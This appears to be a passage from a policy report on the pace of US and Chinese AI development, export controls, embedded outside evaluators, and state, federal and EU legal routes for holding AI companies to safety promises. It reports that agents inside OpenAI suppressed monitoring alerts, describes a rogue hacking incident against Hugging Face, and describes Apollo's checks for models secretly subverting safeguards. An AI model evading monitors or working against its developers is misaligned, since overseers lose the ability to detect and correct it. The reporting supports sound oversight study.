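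The effect of limiting automated research is harder to quantify. If AI is starting to speed up the development of its successors, the leading country's lead may soon grow faster than expected from computing power alone. A US limit would give up that gain, while Chinese companies could still automate their own research with weaker models.

### If the law delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, US companies keep developing models but test them for longer before releasing them.

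If US companies held each model back for an extra six months and Chinese developers kept their current pace, China would almost catch up with the US models on sale. But Chinese developers learn from those models, and they would get each new one six months later. If that set them back by the full six months, the gap between Chinese models and the US models on sale would stay the same. If it set them back by only three, that gap would shrink by three months, while the gap between Chinese models and unreleased US models would grow by three.

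ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true US lead and might widen it, depending on how much of what China learns comes from released models. A delay does not stop theft or careless talk among researchers, and a stolen model is worth more if nobody else can buy it. US companies would also lose sales during a delay, although the author doubts that Chinese companies would gain all of them.

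A release delay therefore harms the US lead least, but it also does the least to reduce dangers that arise inside companies, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether China would innovate more if it could not copy

If Chinese developers lost access to American work, they might invent more themselves. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes incentives for Chinese policymakers to build a self-reliant chip industry and to get more out of less computing power. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The company says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times as large.

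ChinaTalk grants that Chinese companies have made important efficiency gains but doubts that a shortage of computing power makes them more inventive overall. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and American companies can also adopt Chinese ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

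US companies have recently made distillation harder, which offers a first test of how much Chinese developers rely on it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites people familiar with Zhipu who say that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because of such safeguards. This supports the view that Chinese progress depends on American models, but the sources are anonymous, and a delay of a few weeks is common in the industry. Moonshot, a Beijing company, denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

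The safeguards may not work either. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. US companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the code and many of the actions the model takes. Chinese developers can train their own models on both, and can check the code by running it.

New methods also take time to find, so the prospect of Chinese innovation is a better argument against a halt of many years than against a delay of a few months.

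### Why a small lead may matter

A slowdown could do harm well before China caught up. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair their systems, before open models give everyone similar hacking abilities without safeguards. If a slowdown cut the gap from six months to one, the United States would still lead, but hospitals and power companies would have five months less to prepare.

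The average gap may also matter less than the gap in particular skills. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. Those skills are useful for cyberattacks and for building better AI, so the US lead may be smallest where a military would most want an advantage. A country that finds a flaw in its rival's networks first can use it before the rival repairs it, and a lead of weeks might be enough to do so.

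A better model gives no military advantage until soldiers and engineers put it to use. China may have strengths in using AI that model scores don't measure. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that Chinese factories that use AI produce valuable industrial data, and that US export controls are poorly suited to preventing this. If that is right, slowing down or speeding up frontier development would matter less to this part of the competition.

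Qian, a researcher at GovAI, thinks many of China's supposed advantages matter little. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but electricity does not make up for a lack of chips. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Without an agreed number, any lead can seem too short, and the need to get ahead first can always be given as a reason not to regulate.

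### Export controls as a way to buy time

A country that wants to slow down safely can try to lengthen its lead first. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has argued for tighter controls and action against distillation to protect the American advantage in computing power. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both because Chinese models compete with its own, but IFP's estimate suggests that computing power explains much of the lead.

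The controls long had a large gap because they covered shipments of chips but not remote use. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented time on them in Southeast Asia, as described in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports linked him to a former Megaspeed executive.

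Four days later the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule is based on the customer's ultimate ownership, so a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. It can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for recipients headquartered in the US.

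The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip ran at about 40% of its peak speed, 750 of them would perform roughly 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which those chips could complete in a little over seven months. A company could therefore rent enough computing power to reproduce an older model without crossing the limit, but probably not enough to train a new flagship on time. It could not easily avoid the limit by splitting a training run between several data centres, because the rule adds up the computing power of sites that share work.

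Moonshot's expectations suggest the rule could matter a great deal. The company rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all access to those providers, it would expect the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

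The chip rule will take time to have an effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards against distillation to have an earlier effect, because they disrupt the later training that improves existing models, while the chip rule affects pretraining of the next flagship models (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide each case separately. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, thinks 2027 will show whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

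If the rule halved the computing power available to Chinese developers, the US advantage would rise from 16 times to 32 times. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would add about three months to the US lead, enough to make up for a complete American stop of 90 days. Followers would recover part of the gain, and more of it over time if the controls pushed China to make better chips. Trump acknowledged that problem in November, when he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", but that if the United States sold none, the Chinese would "make them themselves".

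Congress may go further. Business Standard reported that the Nvidia affair emboldened members who want stricter export controls. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) says both chambers were already working on bills about distillation in May.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States would not need to protect its lead during a slowdown if China slowed down too. Trump and Xi Jinping have met twice since Amodei's September essay, but neither meeting produced a limit on the pace of AI development.

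Before his summit with Xi in Washington on 25 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, saw "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Some analysts thought the new channel might prove the most important result of the visit (The News International, *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?*, 2026). A channel for reporting incidents would at least give each side some practice in telling the other about failures.

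Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". That went further than anything he had said in September, but he did not say what the guardrails would cover or when talks on them would begin (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

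Xi has spoken about safety in general terms. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, he told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". His statement is compatible with pacing but does not commit China to it, since a government can believe its own laboratories are keeping AI under control while moving fast.

Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who believe that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. They have some grounds for this, because Amodei's essay is a call for democracies to keep their lead as large as possible while they seek an agreement. Washington could offer to ease export controls in return for Chinese limits, but the controls could also convince Beijing that a slowdown is a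 trap. The experts Qi cites also call for more coordination between major economies, so their suspicion does not rule out talks.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The effects of the new safeguards and the chip rule should show how much China depends on the United States. If following US developers closely saves Chinese developers about half a year, the gap should widen from six or seven months towards 13 as they lose access to American models. If the gap stays near six months, Chinese developers can replace what they lose with their own work, and a US slowdown would shrink the lead by more than ChinaTalk expects. Early evidence will come from the scores and release dates of GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4, which may not arrive until the middle of 2027.

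The two measures overlap, but comparing companies would help researchers separate their effects. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If all four fall behind by similar amounts, the safeguards against distillation are the more likely cause. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall much further behind, the chip rule probably matters more.

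Companies and governments mostly keep the other useful figures private. The date on which each American model finished training would show how much longer the true lead is than the public one. An accurate count of China's computing power, including rented and smuggled chips, would replace the least certain part of the 16-to-1 ratio. Giving the best models from both countries private tests of hacking and automated research would measure the lead in the abilities that worry both sides most, without the risk that a developer had trained its model on the answers.

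## Whether outside checks work without legal force

Several disputes over the pace of AI depend on facts only the companies know, such as when a model finished training or how much a promised delay slowed the work. Outside checkers could confirm them. The Accord's signatories promised to hire an auditor or evaluator, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders see much more than an auditor usually does. By 4 December, outsiders had worked inside both companies long enough to show what a voluntary check can find and what happens to the findings.

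### What a checker needs

An outside check has to meet five needs before the public can rely on it:

- **Access:** The checker can see the models, records and people that matter, including those the company would rather not show.
- **Independence:** The company cannot threaten the checker's income or future work because it dislikes a finding.
- **Competence:** The checker has enough skill, staff and time to find problems that the company missed.
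- **Freedom to publish:** The checker decides what the public learns, apart from genuine secrets.
- **A duty to act:** Someone has to respond to a dangerous finding, and that person does not profit from ignoring it.

A check can meet most of these needs and still fail. The regulators of the Boeing 737 MAX had the power to act but not enough access. Embedded evaluators may learn a great deal about a model, but they lack the power to stop anyone from training or releasing it.

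The needs can also conflict. A company will open more of its records to people it already trusts, and those people may be its business partners.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

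Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture earns more from the partnership than from the review, a harsh report could put that larger income at risk. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

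In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people with access to everything an employee can read may spend most of their time keeping up with new material.

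OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said the work also supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | A significant limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. |
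| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers a single run. |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

Apollo's task is the most useful for judging a safety case. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An OpenAI safety case for a training run would rely on similar claims. If Apollo found that one was false, OpenAI would have to explain why the run was still safe.

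### How far the access falls short

Many safety researchers objected that OpenAI's terms did not give assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee with a complaint about management would have to expect management to learn of the conversation.

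OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi worries that the firings could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but he knows better than most people what those investigators needed to see.

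The most important omission is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. In Amodei's plan, that is the main job of an embedded evaluator. The assessors may discover a flaw in a model or a test, but nobody has asked them to find out whether staff skipped a required review.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims.

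Reuters reported that both companies also feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. That fear is reasonable, because expert evaluators are few and tend to work with several companies. METR, for instance, studied Anthropic this autumn and has now agreed to assess OpenAI.

The remedies under discussion have drawbacks. Company employees might watch the evaluators at work, which would make other staff less willing to speak frankly. Companies might also bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

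Technology can reduce the need for trust in some cases. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts stops a company from training its model on them. This helps most when the evaluator is testing a finished model, but an evaluator who wants to know why staff ignored a warning still has to talk to them.

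### Who controls the report

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before had control of their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. So a new evaluator has to build a good relationship with Anthropic before it can criticise the company freely. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to redact confidential information.

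OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have improved since the summer. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI, the company may ask Apollo to remove confidential details but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can at least tell readers about the refusal.

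Evaluators who need a company's invitation can still publish criticism of it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research. Anthropic later gave METR more access.

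METR can be critical partly because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. A company that disliked METR's findings could still decline to invite it back.

Competence is harder to secure than independence. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators acknowledged the agents' weakness in their own report. A longer stay would help with the volume of material. But researchers also lack good ways to understand what many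 AI agents are doing when they work together, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, and more time alone would not solve that.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November, shows how much outsiders can learn from deeper access. The work began before Amodei's September pledge and was separate from the embedded evaluations. From mid-August to late October, METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The data included test scores for unreleased models.

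The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that researchers used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Outsiders would probably have missed part of this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Data from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October made that argument much harder to defend.

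METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The evidence for AI's role is weaker than the evidence that progress sped up. Some of it comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, in which users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, noting that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

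Individuals could become 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubles. Suppose AI makes staff 12 times as fast at 52% of the work and leaves the other 48% unchanged. The work then takes 0.48 + 0.52/12, or about 0.52, of the time it used to take, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1.9. The work AI cannot speed up soon determines the overall pace, so it matters a great deal whether such bottlenecks exist, although the calculation does not show that the staff were right.

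METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is good if the details would help rivals, but only people who have seen them can judge that.

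The study also covers only one company, and its index measures performance on well-specified tasks better than the ability to choose a good research question. METR's own team disagreed about some points. But thezvi notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

Nobody outside Anthropic had the power to act on the result. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's interval extends well below a doubling, so Anthropic could reasonably disagree, but the policy lets Anthropic itself decide whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

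The study cannot have caused Anthropic's pretraining delay, because the company disclosed the delay in October, before the study was published. But Anthropic had the underlying data all along and may have acted on it.

### The government's own tester

The federal government's outside checker is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration. It also announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, but White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished the June executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

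CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. If the results are bad, it can warn the developer and other officials, but it cannot block the release. The export-control power that officials used in June belongs to its parent agency, the Commerce Department.

CAISSI has also lost much of its ability to inform the public. After Trump signed the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. They had not resumed by early November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

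The same article, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISSI staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. This is consistent with CNA's earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information's report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

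Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The administration has promised not to hinder that industry, so a finding that a model is too dangerous to release would be politically awkward. Supporters of the move think it could give CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, because a private warning to someone who can restrict a model may do more good than a public report that everyone ignores. But the public could not know whether CAISSI had given such a warning or whether anyone had acted on it.

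CAISI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. The White House removed one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

### State laws that turn promises into duties

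A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, most directly under California's SB 53. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

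A $1 million fine is small for a frontier company. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The law therefore depends more on publicity and on companies' reluctance to be caught breaking it than on the fine. The law also covers only the framework a company publishes to comply with it, so it does not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a separate document.

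SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to state, when it releases a new frontier model, how far they were involved. It does not require an outside audit, so a company that used no third parties could comply by saying so.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. A compliance audit checks whether a company does what it has promised, which OpenAI left out of its four assessments. It does not necessarily assess whether those promises are adequate.

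New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to drop that clause, which was the closest any of these three states came to a general power to keep a frontier model off the market.

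### Lawsuits over deception and harm

Older laws can apply to AI companies too. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He claims OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, and he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

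*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring monitoring and secure testing. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state objects to.

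Part of Bonta's evidence is OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Lawsuits like this give companies a reason to keep their promises, but can also lead them to disclose less. A legal duty to report incidents reduces that problem because withholding them would also be a violation.

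The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims nationwide, and Tom's Guide noted that it has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories. For a first deceptive claim, the agency usually obtains an order rather than a fine. If the company later breaks the order, the agency can seek about $53,000 for each violation. Facebook, for example, settled a case over broken privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. But that fine came seven years after the settlement, which is a long time in AI, and the agency's chairman now also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

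Investors may have the strongest financial claims. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, WPXI reported. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue if the offering documents contained a materially false statement, without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. They can recover no more than the offering price, so their claims could not exceed $81 billion in total. If the truth about a false safety claim pushed the shares 10% below that price, the claims could reach about $8 billion. For statements made after the listing, investors generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

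These sums are far larger than any state penalty, but they compensate shareholders for losses, not the public for the danger. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as a company saying it takes safety seriously. Anthropic can therefore reduce its legal risk by keeping its specific promises or by making fewer.

Finally, people injured by an AI system can sue for negligence, and promises such as the Accord may help them show what reasonable care involves. Compensation has no general limit, but courts often reject claims from people who lost money without suffering an injury or property damage. Many victims of a large cyberattack could be in that position.

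The table compares the main routes that will be open by January 2027. The last column applies if Congress passes a law that overrides state rules written specifically for frontier AI.

| Route | Who can sue or fine | Maximum | Available from | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | No |
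| California's Unfair Competition Law | Mainly the attorney general and local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Already in force | Probably |
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission | About $53,000 per violation of an existing order | Already in force | Yes |
| Securities law, for Anthropic's offering | Investors, and the federal securities regulator | For investors, the offering price of their shares | November 2026 | Yes |
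| Negligence | Injured people and businesses | No general limit | Already in force | Probably |

### What the European Commission can do

Unlike these American routes, European law lets officials compel outside checks. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model for testing, either by its own staff or by independent experts it appoints.

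If the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can do either before anyone is hurt. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

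This power covers only the European market, though. The Commission could keep a model from European customers, but its developer could still use it in California to build the next one. Losing European sales would be expensive enough to make most companies comply, but a company that valued its lead over its rivals more than those sales could continue anyway.

### The dispute over preemption

Congress could remove some existing state duties before adding any federal ones. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the White House has asked Congress to preempt them.

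Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot reasonably build the same model to 50 different standards. They also object that a large state such as California can in effect set rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere did not elect its legislature. The first argument is strongest where state rules conflict. The laws in California and New York mostly require similar documents and reports, so a company can usually comply with both, but different deadlines and definitions still add cost.

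Amodei opposed the 2025 attempt at preemption. He wants Congress to keep existing liability law in place and let states go further than federal law. Zvi agrees about frontier models but would accept preemption on other subjects, such as deepfakes and content labels. Both object that the 2025 attempt would have removed state rules without replacing them.

The effect of preemption would depend on its wording. A law that displaced only state rules on frontier models would end SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audits. Anthropic and OpenAI could still follow their frameworks, but states could no longer penalise them under those laws for failing to. A broader law that also displaced state claims over harm from AI could stop suits like Bonta's and many negligence claims. Federal rules against deceptive practices and securities fraud would survive either version, so the remaining legal pressure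 would mostly concern what companies say about safety rather than what they do.

### No power to order a slowdown first

Even with every state law in place, these American routes can be used mainly against broken promises, false statements and past harm. An attorney general could use SB 53 against a developer that ignored its own commitment to stop, but the developer wrote the commitment and can change it. An Illinois auditor could report that a company had broken its own rules, but the company could keep training while it corrected the violations.

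Bonta's suit could have the largest effect. If a judge ordered OpenAI to secure its testing before continuing, the order could slow the company considerably. But it would come only after the attack on Hugging Face and possibly years of litigation, and it would not bind Anthropic or Google. None of these laws lets an official delay a training run that follows the developer's own rules and has not yet hurt anyone.
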